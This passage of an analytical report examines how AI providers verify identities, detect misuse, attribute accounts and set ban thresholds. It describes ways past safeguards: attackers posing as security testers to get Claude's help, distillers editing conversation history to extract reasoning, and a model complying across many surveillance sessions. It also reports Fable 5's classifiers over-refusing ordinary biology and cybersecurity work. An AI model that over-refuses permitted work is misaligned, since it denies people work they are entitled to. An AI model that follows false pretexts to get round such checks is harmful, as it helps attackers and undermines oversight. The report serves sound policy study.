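The biology programmes put more weight on institutions. An organisation that wants looser safeguards on OpenAI's general models applies through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Under the contract, customers also attest to internal safeguards, including a named person responsible for insider threats, and commit to reporting suspected misuse within 24 hours.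 OpenAI may end access in its "sole discretion", without a refund.

OpenAI has a separate model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions for access: research with a clear public benefit, good governance and safety oversight, and secure access limited to approved users. At the model's launch in April, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply. Since September 11, the model has been open to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for laboratories at American universities.

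Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the first participants had enrolled, when only American organisations had access to the model the program offered. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, a newer model. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, but its safeguards allow more professional work.

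Researchers outside the programme still have access to some models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explained in August that the Fable models would block professional biology and drug-development questions, leaving biologists with the company's Opus models. This is an inconvenience for a university laboratory waiting for approval, but a competent scientist with no institution may be excluded permanently, at least by OpenAI, whose biology programmes admit only organisations.

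Institutional checks make more sense in biology than in cybersecurity, because making a dangerous pathogen takes a laboratory, materials and trained staff, and a real institution already has people who supervise all three. But supervision can fail. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, worked at a US Army biodefence laboratory and would have passed almost any check of identity and affiliation. He died before trial, and some scientists doubt the FBI's conclusion. Because of this insider risk, OpenAI asks in its contract about insiders as well as the institution.

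### The proposal to check foreign cloud customers

Providers run all these checks voluntarily. The US government has considered making some of them compulsory for cloud companies, whose computers can run models that no frontier provider controls. In January 2021, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to write rules on verifying foreign customers. The department's proposal, published in January 2024, would require American cloud companies to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details and contact information, verify the customer's identity, identify beneficial owners, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks.

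The comment period closed in April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order behind the AI reporting duty but left his own 2021 order in force, so the proposed customer checks still had a legal basis, but nobody had to carry them out.

Even a final rule would fit chatbots and APIs poorly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that customer checks on AI training usually deal with large, identifiable companies that book computers for long jobs. Someone using a finished model may send thousands of small, software-generated requests. A cloud company could spend a week investigating a customer who wants 10,000 chips, but not everyone who wants a chatbot.

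### What an identity proves

Passing a document and face check shows that someone presented an apparently genuine ID and resembled the photograph. Passing a business check shows that a company is on a register and that the applicant is authorised to act for it. Neither check shows what the customer intends to do. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese application form for its cybersecurity programme, says the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse but should greatly reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards.

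The ID may also belong to somebody else. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, and Chapman kept the workers' company laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The companies paid these workers salaries and still didn't know who they were. A live selfie would make a stolen document harder to use, but it does little against someone who rents out their identity and shows their own face.

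Checks work better against operations that need many accounts. If renting an identity costs $50, a lone attacker who needs only one will pay, but a developer who wants 10,000 accounts to copy a model's abilities through distillation would have to pay $500,000 and recruit 10,000 people. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, so OpenAI's limit of one verification per person targets a real weakness. But the limit does nothing where an ordinary account needs no verification. Anthropic also used a method that required no ID. Distillers had extracted Claude's thinking by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of that thinking, so Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this.

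Resellers are another gap. If a company buys access from a provider and sells it to 5,000 people, the provider has verified only the company. Banks have a comparable problem with accounts they hold for other banks, and they rely largely on the other bank's checks. AI providers have been stricter with their riskiest capabilities. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access, pass it through or build it into a product for outsiders. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude to serve clients only after a separate application, and does not yet accept products in which the client can prompt the model. These limits are sensible, but they rely on the customer's promise to follow them, which a dishonest reseller would also give.

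Providers should therefore give identity limited weight. It can help to show that an account belongs to someone they have already banned, or that a tester works for a testing firm, but it cannot replace evidence of what the person did. Anthropic appears to take this view of its own programme, since approved organisations must by default let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse.

### Privacy and people without documents

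Identity checks also create new risks for users who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic introduced its checks, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about how the company would store and use their data. Anthropic says that it does not train models on the data and that its contracts restrict what Persona may do with it. Those promises are worthwhile, but they don't protect the data from hackers. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had breached an outside customer-service company and might have obtained the ID photographs of about 70,000 users.

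Losing anonymity is worse with an AI account than with an account at many other companies, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and trouble with the police. Keeping the ID with a separate company reduces what a single breach would expose, but the provider can still connect the person to the conversations, and a court can order it to do so.

Other people cannot complete the identity check because they have no accepted ID. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Many more have digital or temporary paper IDs, which OpenAI and Anthropic both reject. The AI companies are stricter here than American banks, which may verify someone through a credit agency or another independent record without seeing a photo ID. Neither company advertises this option for individuals.

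The main claimed benefit of identity checks is more precise bans. A provider that knows who its customers are can exclude a known offender without blocking a whole network or region, and can leave an authorised tester alone. This is plausible, but neither company has published figures comparing wrongful bans or missed cases among verified and unverified users. The more accurately a system identifies people, the harder it also becomes to get around a wrongful ban. Someone wrongly banned from an anonymous account can open another, even if the rules forbid it, but may be unable to do so if the ban is linked to their passport.

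The case for requiring ID is therefore strongest where the capability is dangerous and a refusal still leaves the person with the ordinary service, as in the cybersecurity and biology programmes. It is much weaker for ordinary accounts. A provider that wants ID from someone who has used a chatbot for two years should have a specific reason to ask, accept more than one kind of proof, and let staff correct the result.

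## Detecting misuse and choosing which accounts to examine

Providers look for misuse in account activity because an identity check reveals little about what a customer will do with a model. Automated systems flag accounts, and staff examine at least some of them. The main difficulty is that serious misuse is rare, so even a very accurate detector can raise far more false flags than true ones.

### Where flags come from

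In its April 2026 account of how it handles violent users, OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among its tools.

Hash-matching is the most reliable of these methods and the narrowest. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of an uploaded image and compares it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images, so it can't recognise new ones. A classifier can, but it makes more mistakes. For that reason, OpenAI has a human moderator check what its image classifiers find, according to its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them and a classifier for new images produced 2,018. Blocklists also match activity against known items, such as the addresses of illegal websites.

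Most misuse of a chatbot is in text that nobody has written before, so matching it against known material doesn't help. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude, each instructed or trained to recognise a particular kind of violation. Several can run at once on the same conversation.

Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic's researchers built to reduce it. The first stage is a probe, a tiny classifier that uses the main model's internal activity. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to a summary by United Nations University, and a larger classifier then examines only those. Anthropic points out that the first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

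A reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, can consider a message in context. For example, a question about how long a body takes to decompose looks innocent after twelve chapters of a detective novel but suspicious after an hour of angry messages about a former wife.

Other signals don't depend on what users write. Anthropic compares an account's activity with typical use, looking for things like sudden spikes. A spike alone is weak evidence of misuse, since a student's use may also jump the week before a thesis is due. Anthropic also checks its own records against outside reports of threats. Payment records can help too, for instance if one stolen card paid for sixty accounts.

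Outsiders also send tips, but they can't see private conversations, so they mostly know about misuse that has already reached a victim or the public. Their tips also help only if the provider reads them. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form by posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reporting harmful answers from ChatGPT. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reports were about the chatbot's answers, not another user's conduct, so the test doesn't show how OpenAI handles a tip about a dangerous person.

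### Adding up the signals

Someone who asks a chatbot for thirty short comments about a new tax, each in the voice of a different pensioner, could be preparing a classroom exercise. But if 200 accounts ask for comments on the same tax in the same week, and one card pays for all of them, somebody is probably faking public opinion. The evidence is the repetition and the shared card, neither of which is visible in a single message.

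Anthropic looks for such patterns with what it calls hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for account-level problems. The company uses this method to monitor possible hacking and the feature that lets Claude operate a computer.

Microsoft describes a simpler method for the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud. Its software checks factors such as how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. Employees may then review the flagged material and confirm or correct the classification, except for customers Microsoft has approved for modified monitoring. OpenAI's 2024 report describes a running record of each account's violations, which people have typically reviewed individually. The record triggers automatic warnings and can lead to termination for repeated misuse.

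Counting flags without adjusting for usage is unfair to heavy users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. Over 180 days, someone who sends five messages a day can expect an average of 0.45 false flags, while a programmer whose software sends 200 a day can expect 18. A rule that triggered a review after ten flags would select the programmer just for sending more messages. The provider needs to compare the number of flags with the amount of use.

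Flags from the same classifier also tend to share a cause. If a toxicologist's work sets off a poison classifier once, it will probably do so again, and five such flags are hardly more evidence of misuse than one. Two signals of different kinds, such as a request for malware and a payment card already linked to an attack, together are much stronger evidence.

Adding up flags across accounts makes sense if the accounts belong to the same person. But if a provider wrongly links fifty students because they share a university network, one student's flags count against the other forty-nine. Labels for individual end users, like OpenAI's safety identifiers, reduce this problem for business customers. Anthropic also accepts such labels, and Microsoft uses them to show a customer which of its users appear to be abusive.

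### The safety margin

Classifiers also block requests during a conversation, and Anthropic deliberately accepts many false positives there. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a safety margin. Only requests that looked very clearly safe got through, and the margin was much larger than for any earlier model.

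The reasoning is sound when mistakenly blocking a request does little harm. Suppose that answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. Blocking then makes sense whenever the chance that a request is harmful is above roughly 1 in 1,000, so nearly all the requests blocked near that threshold will be harmless. Fable 5 also reduced the harm of mistaken blocks by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user still got an answer. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

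The blocks mainly affected people in a few fields. At first Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. It acknowledged blocking "a large fraction" of low-risk requests, which include scanning publicly accessible systems, although it didn't find them very worrying.

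Anthropic has since narrowed the safety margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing. In September, Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, the next version. It still kept a wide margin for cybersecurity because the new model was better at hacking, and it expected the safeguards to keep blocking some harmless work.

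The August figure suggests that a block in the margin is weak evidence about a user. If the new classifier works as intended, roughly 85% of the earlier biology blocks stopped requests that Anthropic later chose to allow. A company that had counted those blocks as violations would have accumulated violation records on doctors and biology students.

A margin of error that is acceptable for blocking a request is too wide for banning an account. A biologist whose request is wrongly blocked still gets an answer from a weaker model, but a wrongful ban takes away every model the company offers. A ban is also less urgent, because the block has already stopped the dangerous answer. Mistakes also accumulate with use, so at a rate of 5%, a person would set off the safeguards about five times in 100 sessions.

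A provider can use the same classifier to block requests and to send accounts to a reviewer if it sets a low threshold for blocking and a much higher one for review. A score above the higher threshold would justify only a closer look at the account, since how sure the provider must be before a ban is a separate question.

### Why most flags can be false

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are misusing the service. The precision of the flags is the share of flagged accounts that broke the rule. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real provider.

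A hypothetical provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1 in 10,000 is used for serious misuse. That makes 10,000 offending accounts and 99,990,000 others. The provider's detector flags 95% of the offending accounts and 0.1% of the others. Reviewers examine every flagged account, confirming 90% of the correct flags and clearing 98% of the false ones.

| | Offenders | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
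| Accounts | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9,500 | 99,990 |
| Banned after review | 8,550 | about 2,000 |
| Keeping access | 1,450 | about 99,988,000 |

The detector raises 109,490 flags, of which 9,500 are true, so its precision is about 9%. Precision is this low because the 0.1% false-flag rate applies to non-offenders, who outnumber offenders 9,999 to 1. Review raises precision to 81%, which still leaves nearly one ban in five wrongful. The detector misses 500 offenders and reviewers mistakenly clear another 950, for a total of 1,450 missed cases.

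In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of offenders whom the detector catches and f the share of other customers whom it wrongly flags:

precision = bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f)

To reach 90% precision without reviewers, the provider in the example would have to cut f a hundredfold, from 0.1% to about 0.001%. Catching more offenders would barely help, because even a detector that caught all of them would have a precision of only about 9% at the same false-flag rate.

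The base rate matters just as much. The next table keeps the same detector and reviewers and changes only how common misuse is.

| Base rate | Precision of flags | Correct bans | Wrongful bans | Missed cases | Precision of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 85,500 | about 2,000 | 14,500 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 8,550 | about 2,000 | 1,450 | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 855 | about 2,000 | 145 | 30% |

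The number of wrongful bans is nearly the same in all three cases, because almost everyone is innocent in each, but the number of correct bans changes. A detection system that works well for spam could therefore do badly for biological weapons, even with identical error rates. A flag is weaker evidence when the misuse is rarer, and the misuse that providers fear most is probably also among the rarest.

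Nobody outside the companies knows the base rates of misuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. If each report concerned a different account, that would be about 1 in 8,000 accounts on a service with a billion. But several reports can concern the same account, and other kinds of misuse may be far more or less common.

### Which accounts to examine first

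At ten minutes each, the 109,490 flags in the example would take about 18,000 hours to review, which roughly ten full-time reviewers could do in a year. At the same rate, reviewing the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in six months would take 1.9 million hours, so staff almost certainly did not examine most of them individually.

Reviewers should prioritise accounts by the severity of the possible harm as well as its probability. An account with a 5% chance of belonging to someone planning a shooting should come before one with a 90% chance of sending spam. OpenAI described a similar approach in April. Its trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation, dismiss the flag or give it low priority, or pass the case on for a more detailed review. A smaller group of cases with signs of serious real-world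 harm gets an in-depth investigation using structured criteria.

In that description, trained staff assess an account or conversation whenever the system flags it. OpenAI's transparency page, updated a week later, says only that the team "may review" flagged content. The difference could be loose drafting, but it matters to anyone who is banned because of a flag that nobody checked.

### When reviewers defer to the machine

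The example assumes that reviewers judge each flag for themselves. If they simply approved every flag, the provider would correctly ban 9,500 offenders and wrongly ban 99,990 other people. The number of offenders missed would fall from 1,450 to 500, so a manager who counted only the offenders caught would see an improvement.

Even occasional deference to the flags can greatly increase wrongful bans. If reviewers approve one flag in five without really looking and judge the rest as carefully as before, correct bans rise from 8,550 to 8,740, while wrongful bans rise from about 2,000 to about 21,600, or 71% of all bans.

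People do defer to a machine's answer. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, published in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better but were still right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Reading chat logs takes different skills from reading mammograms, but it can also involve checking an answer that a machine has already given.

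If nine flags in ten are false, a tired reviewer may also start to expect innocence and clear accounts too quickly. If the reviewers in the example confirmed only 60% of the true flags, missed cases would rise from 1,450 to 4,300.

OpenAI's 2024 report says internal experts regularly review its moderators' performance. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, describes regular audits of the classifiers and human review of difficult cases. Such checks work best if the second reviewer hasn't seen the first reviewer's conclusion. A provider could also put accounts it knows to be innocent into the queue and count how many the reviewers ban. This would directly measure reviewers' deference to flags and take little effort.

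### Published error rates

Most of the figures that companies published in 2025 and 2026 do not measure how often accounts are flagged by mistake. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, and United Nations University puts the previous system's false-positive rate at 0.38%. The 0.05% figure is half the 0.1% in the example, but it is a share of exchanges. The share of accounts with at least one false flag would be higher, since most people send more than one message.

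The accuracy section of OpenAI's 2024 report gives only one figure, a 42% improvement in the company's moderation model on an internal test, which doesn't show how often the model is wrong. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human oversight but gives no error rate. The data are in separate spreadsheets.

Social media companies publish more, though their numbers can be misleading. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. If accuracy means the share of removals that were correct, about 222,000 removals were mistakes.

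Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse measure. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that it does not suit problems in which one outcome is much rarer than the other. The detector in the example is 99.9% accurate, but a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate and would miss all 10,000 offenders.

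The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had mistakenly disabled blocking and logging for contractors' conversations. Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations for harmful biology, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about 1 in 111,000. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

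The model may well have been right that most of the 1,197 transcripts contained dangerous biology, since testers write such material on purpose. The people involved were cleared because their identities and jobs were known, and the model did not get that information from the text. The review also can't show how much the model missed, because staff read only those 62 transcripts and 30 of the safety-testing ones, all of which the model had flagged.

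## Weighing the evidence against an account

When a flag reaches an investigator, they first decide whether the account broke a rule. Working out who was behind it, which investigators call attribution, is a separate and often harder task. If a provider is certain that a customer used its model to write ransomware, it has enough evidence for a ban even if it doesn't know who the customer is. Attribution helps the provider find the offender's other accounts, warn victims and enforce rules about ownership or location.

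Outsiders know about this work mainly from threat-intelligence reports, in which providers describe selected investigations. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

### From flag to decision

An investigator starts by reading the activity in context. One Russian user of Claude drafted requests for price quotes, prepared tender documents and looked up suppliers, as any purchasing clerk might. But the user also wrote briefings to a director that described the orders as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic, which banned the account, acknowledges that each request looked mundane by itself.

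The investigator then looks for other accounts belonging to the same people, using evidence such as shared payment cards, network addresses, files and standing instructions. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account because they all ran on the same hosting setup. A shared exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location, is weaker evidence because many strangers can use it. Two of three operations that Anthropic attributed to Chinese local security bodies shared one, but this would prove little without the other evidence, such as reports written to government templates.

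Even correctly linking accounts to each other doesn't show that every one of them misused the service. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that was writing software for attack drones and banned them all, though eight had done only ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine makes sense if the same few people used them, because the team could otherwise move the drone work to another account. The bans are much harder to defend for any accounts that belonged to colleagues who had nothing to do with the drones.

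Sometimes the account's owner is a victim. A French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software. The hacker's traffic was mixed with the owners', so at first sight the owners looked like the attackers. In such cases, the provider should cancel the key and warn the customer.

Next, the investigator compares the activity with evidence from outside the provider. Security companies publish indicators of compromise, such as web addresses and file fingerprints from known attacks, and a provider can search its records for them. In influence campaigns, the investigator can search online for text the model generated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who generated seven tweets from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts.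 It couldn't confirm how the text got there, but coincidence is very unlikely.

How much a finding should change the investigator's estimate depends on how much more common it is among offenders than among innocent customers. In the earlier example of a provider with 100 million accounts, a flagged account had about a 9% chance of belonging to an offender. Suppose the investigator finds that the user connects through a VPN, and flagged offenders do this twice as often as other flagged customers. That doubles the odds, from roughly 1 to 10 to 1 to 5, and raises the probability to about 16%. If the investigator instead finds a stolen customer database, which might be 500 times as common among offenders, the probability rises to about 98%. As with repeated flags from one classifier, the ratios for clues that share a cause can't simply be multiplied together. For example, a user may have both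 a VPN and a foreign phone number because they want to use a service that isn't available locally.

Finally, the investigator states a confidence level. Anthropic had medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran one Chinese monitoring operation, and high confidence that two groups of accounts in the case belonged to the same actor. Anthropic doesn't assign percentages to these terms. US intelligence agencies assign them to terms for likelihood, with "likely" meaning 55% to 80% and "very likely" 80% to 95%. They use "confidence" separately, to describe the quality of the evidence. An analyst can think something very likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one source.

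A provider can ban an account even if it can't establish who is behind it. One user had Claude draft a Chinese-language proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic suspected a link to a Chinese defence manufacturer but couldn't attribute the work to a specific organisation. It banned the account for weapons development and for use from an unsupported region.

### What providers have published

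In May 2024, OpenAI attributed a group of accounts to Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm. According to KQED, the operation had used AI to write articles and social media comments and to invent people to post them. Meta, which could see the operation's activity on Facebook and Instagram, banned Stoic and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI described the banned accounts only as a cluster and did not identify Stoic's client. The New York Times later reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the work, which the ministry denied.

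Anthropic's best-known case, from November 2025, had much less outside support. The company reported that a group had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. After a ten-day investigation, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It didn't say how many accounts it banned, name the victims or explain the attribution in any detail. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that it had also left out the indicators others would need to check their own systems. Anthropic included indicators for many of its cases in September 2026. By then it was calling the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", a weaker claim, though this may just be loose wording.

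OpenAI explained more of its reasoning in February 2026, when it reported banning a ChatGPT account that it linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user had asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports from the user described 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics.

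A user could have invented this or exaggerated it to impress a superior, so OpenAI looked for traces online. The status report mentioned a new hashtag, and OpenAI found a few posts using it from late October, alongside memes that matched the campaign's themes. The user also described operators spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. The hashtag is much better evidence of inside knowledge, because hardly anyone had used it, whereas anyone could have read about the hoax.

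OpenAI also cited Meta and the US Justice Department, which had both connected similar campaigns to Chinese police in 2023. Their findings make the user's story more plausible but don't connect this user to the police, and OpenAI did not publish the evidence that did. It also withheld the user's name and province, and said it couldn't confirm several of the user's claims.

Google has evidence that the other two companies mostly lack. Its May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on its own AI model, Gemini, and on Mandiant, a subsidiary that investigates break-ins for the victims. Google can therefore sometimes compare what an attacker asked Gemini for with what turned up on a victim's computers. In February, according to TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*, Google reported that a Chinese group it calls UNC795 had used Gemini to fix code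 and develop tools for attacking web servers. "UNC" stands for "uncategorised" and marks activity that Google's analysts haven't yet matched to a known group. Google (2026) said it had disabled the accounts associated with the activity in the February report, but not how many there were.

The best-corroborated case in Anthropic's September report began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Claude to produce material for a local radio station. Anthropic acknowledges that most of it looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. But the user had also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to Russia and forged government documents. The outside researchers independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic removed one account and published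 the station's name but not the user's. In a separate case, it banned 16 accounts that it linked with high confidence to Iranian paramilitary and security agencies, relying mostly on what the users had built and written with Claude.

OpenAI's more recent cases give outsiders more to check. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported in August that the company had banned a cluster of Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found 34 were copies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that some researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them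 as affiliates. These findings are good evidence that the institute was a sham, but weaker evidence about the banned accounts, because ChatGPT had not written the website's articles.

In October, OpenAI reported on a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which gave OpenAI a list of claims to investigate. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the centre's local employees had no idea who they were working for and had done their research in good faith. A provider that banned everyone connected with the centre would have banned these employees too.

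### How far to trust the reports

The published cases are a tiny and unusual sample. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, choosing those it knew enough about to assess thoroughly. That number equals less than 0.01% of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. Even if all 832 bans were right, they would be very weak evidence about the rest. The reports also leave out investigations that cleared the user, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

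Providers write the reports about the users they accuse, and those users hardly ever reply. Sometimes the provider also has a stake in the case. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of Chinese origin that claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false", and it may well be right, but it was both the campaign's target and the investigator. Anthropic, which runs a trusted access programme, concludes from its biology cases that the most advanced biological capabilities are safe only in such programmes.

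On the other hand, the reports contain admissions that a company writing mainly for publicity would probably leave out. Anthropic acknowledges that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. Some of the evidence is hard to explain innocently. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, some users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

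Outside corroboration usually supports only part of a case. The FBI has warned the public about a scam in which criminals pose as lawyers who recover stolen money, and OpenAI banned accounts that it connected to that scam. The warning confirms that the scam existed, but only OpenAI has the records linking the accounts to it. The reports are therefore good evidence that serious misuse happens and that investigators can find it, but much weaker evidence that any particular ban was correct, except where someone outside the company identified the people involved.

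### How sure a provider should be

Even a good investigation usually leaves some doubt. Let p be the probability that the customer broke the rule, W the cost of a wrongful ban and M the cost of a missed case. A ban does harm only if the customer is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Leaving the account open does harm only if the customer is guilty, so its expected cost is pM. Banning is therefore better when

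pM > (1 − p)W, or equivalently p > W ÷ (W + M)

If banning an innocent customer is as bad as missing a case of misuse, the provider should ban when the probability of misuse is above 50%. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a wrongful ban, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. With a 10% threshold, the provider will ban some people who are probably innocent. This doesn't mean that 90% of banned customers are innocent, because for many of them the probability of misuse will be far above 10%.

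The 0.1% threshold could lead to an alarming number of wrongful bans. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 is working on a biological weapon. The detector in the earlier example would flag about 950 offenders and 100,000 other customers, so each flagged account would have a 0.9% chance of belonging to an offender. By the formula, the provider should ban them all without reading any of their conversations. But if it decides that a missed case is only 99 times as bad as a wrongful ban, rather than 999 times, the threshold rises to 1% and it should ban none of them. Whether 100,000 customers were wrongly banned would depend on the choice between 99 and 999, and nobody can estimate the harm that precisely.

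M should include only the harm that a ban would prevent. Providers can easily overestimate it, because determined users often have alternatives. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. It also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on other models and kept working. If a ban prevents only a tenth of the harm, a ratio of 999 falls to about 100 and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

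They can also underestimate W because most of it falls on the customer, who may lose the tool they work with, while the company loses a subscription. Banks have a similar incentive when they drop customers who cost too much to check.

The best answer to very low thresholds for a ban is to suspend the account for a few days and investigate, which gives the provider an option between banning someone and doing nothing. Suppose the probability of misuse is 1%, a missed case is 999 times as bad as a wrongful ban, and a short suspension is a twentieth as bad for an innocent customer as a ban. Suppose also that the suspension stops the harm while it lasts, and that the investigators wrongly conclude that 2% of innocent customers misused the model.

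| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the account open | 9.99W |
| Ban at once | 0.99W |
| Suspend, then hold a review that misses 1 offender in 10 | 1.07W |
| Suspend, then hold a review that misses 1 offender in 100 | 0.17W |

The quick review is slightly worse than banning everyone, because each offender it clears can do so much harm. The careful review is far better than either. A reversible measure therefore solves the problem only if a thorough investigation follows. The provider can also reduce the harm from its remaining mistakes by restoring the account but keeping the dangerous capability blocked.

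### Standards for spam, cybercrime and weapons work

The formula justifies acting on weaker evidence when the misuse is worse, whereas courts demand stronger evidence for more serious accusations. The following standards would respect both by letting providers act quickly on weak evidence when the danger is great, but requiring better evidence before making a ban permanent.

| Suspected misuse | Evidence needed to suspend or limit | Evidence needed to ban |
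|---|---|---|
| Spam | More likely than not | More likely than not for a new account, highly probable for an established one |
| Cybercrime | Specific facts that point to an attack | More likely than not, after a chance to show authorisation |
| Weapons work | Specific facts, even if the probability is only about 1% | More likely than not, with the dangerous capability blocked while serious doubt remains |

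When a day-old account is suspected of spam, banning an innocent user and missing a spammer are about equally bad, so a 50% probability of guilt is a reasonable threshold for a ban. Spammers work in bulk, and the harm from many small offences adds up, but providers can deal with this by looking at accounts together, which also produces better evidence, instead of lowering the threshold. Because the process may affect millions of people, there is good reason to set a higher threshold for established customers, who have more to lose.

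Cybercrime often moves too fast for a full investigation. In one case Anthropic describes, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that sees this happening should suspend the account first and investigate afterwards. This may cut off a defender during an emergency, since someone investigating a break-in may handle the same malware as the intruder, so the provider should answer appeals against these suspensions within hours. A 10% threshold would be too low for a permanent ban, because many honest testers would be above it until the provider asked them for a contract.

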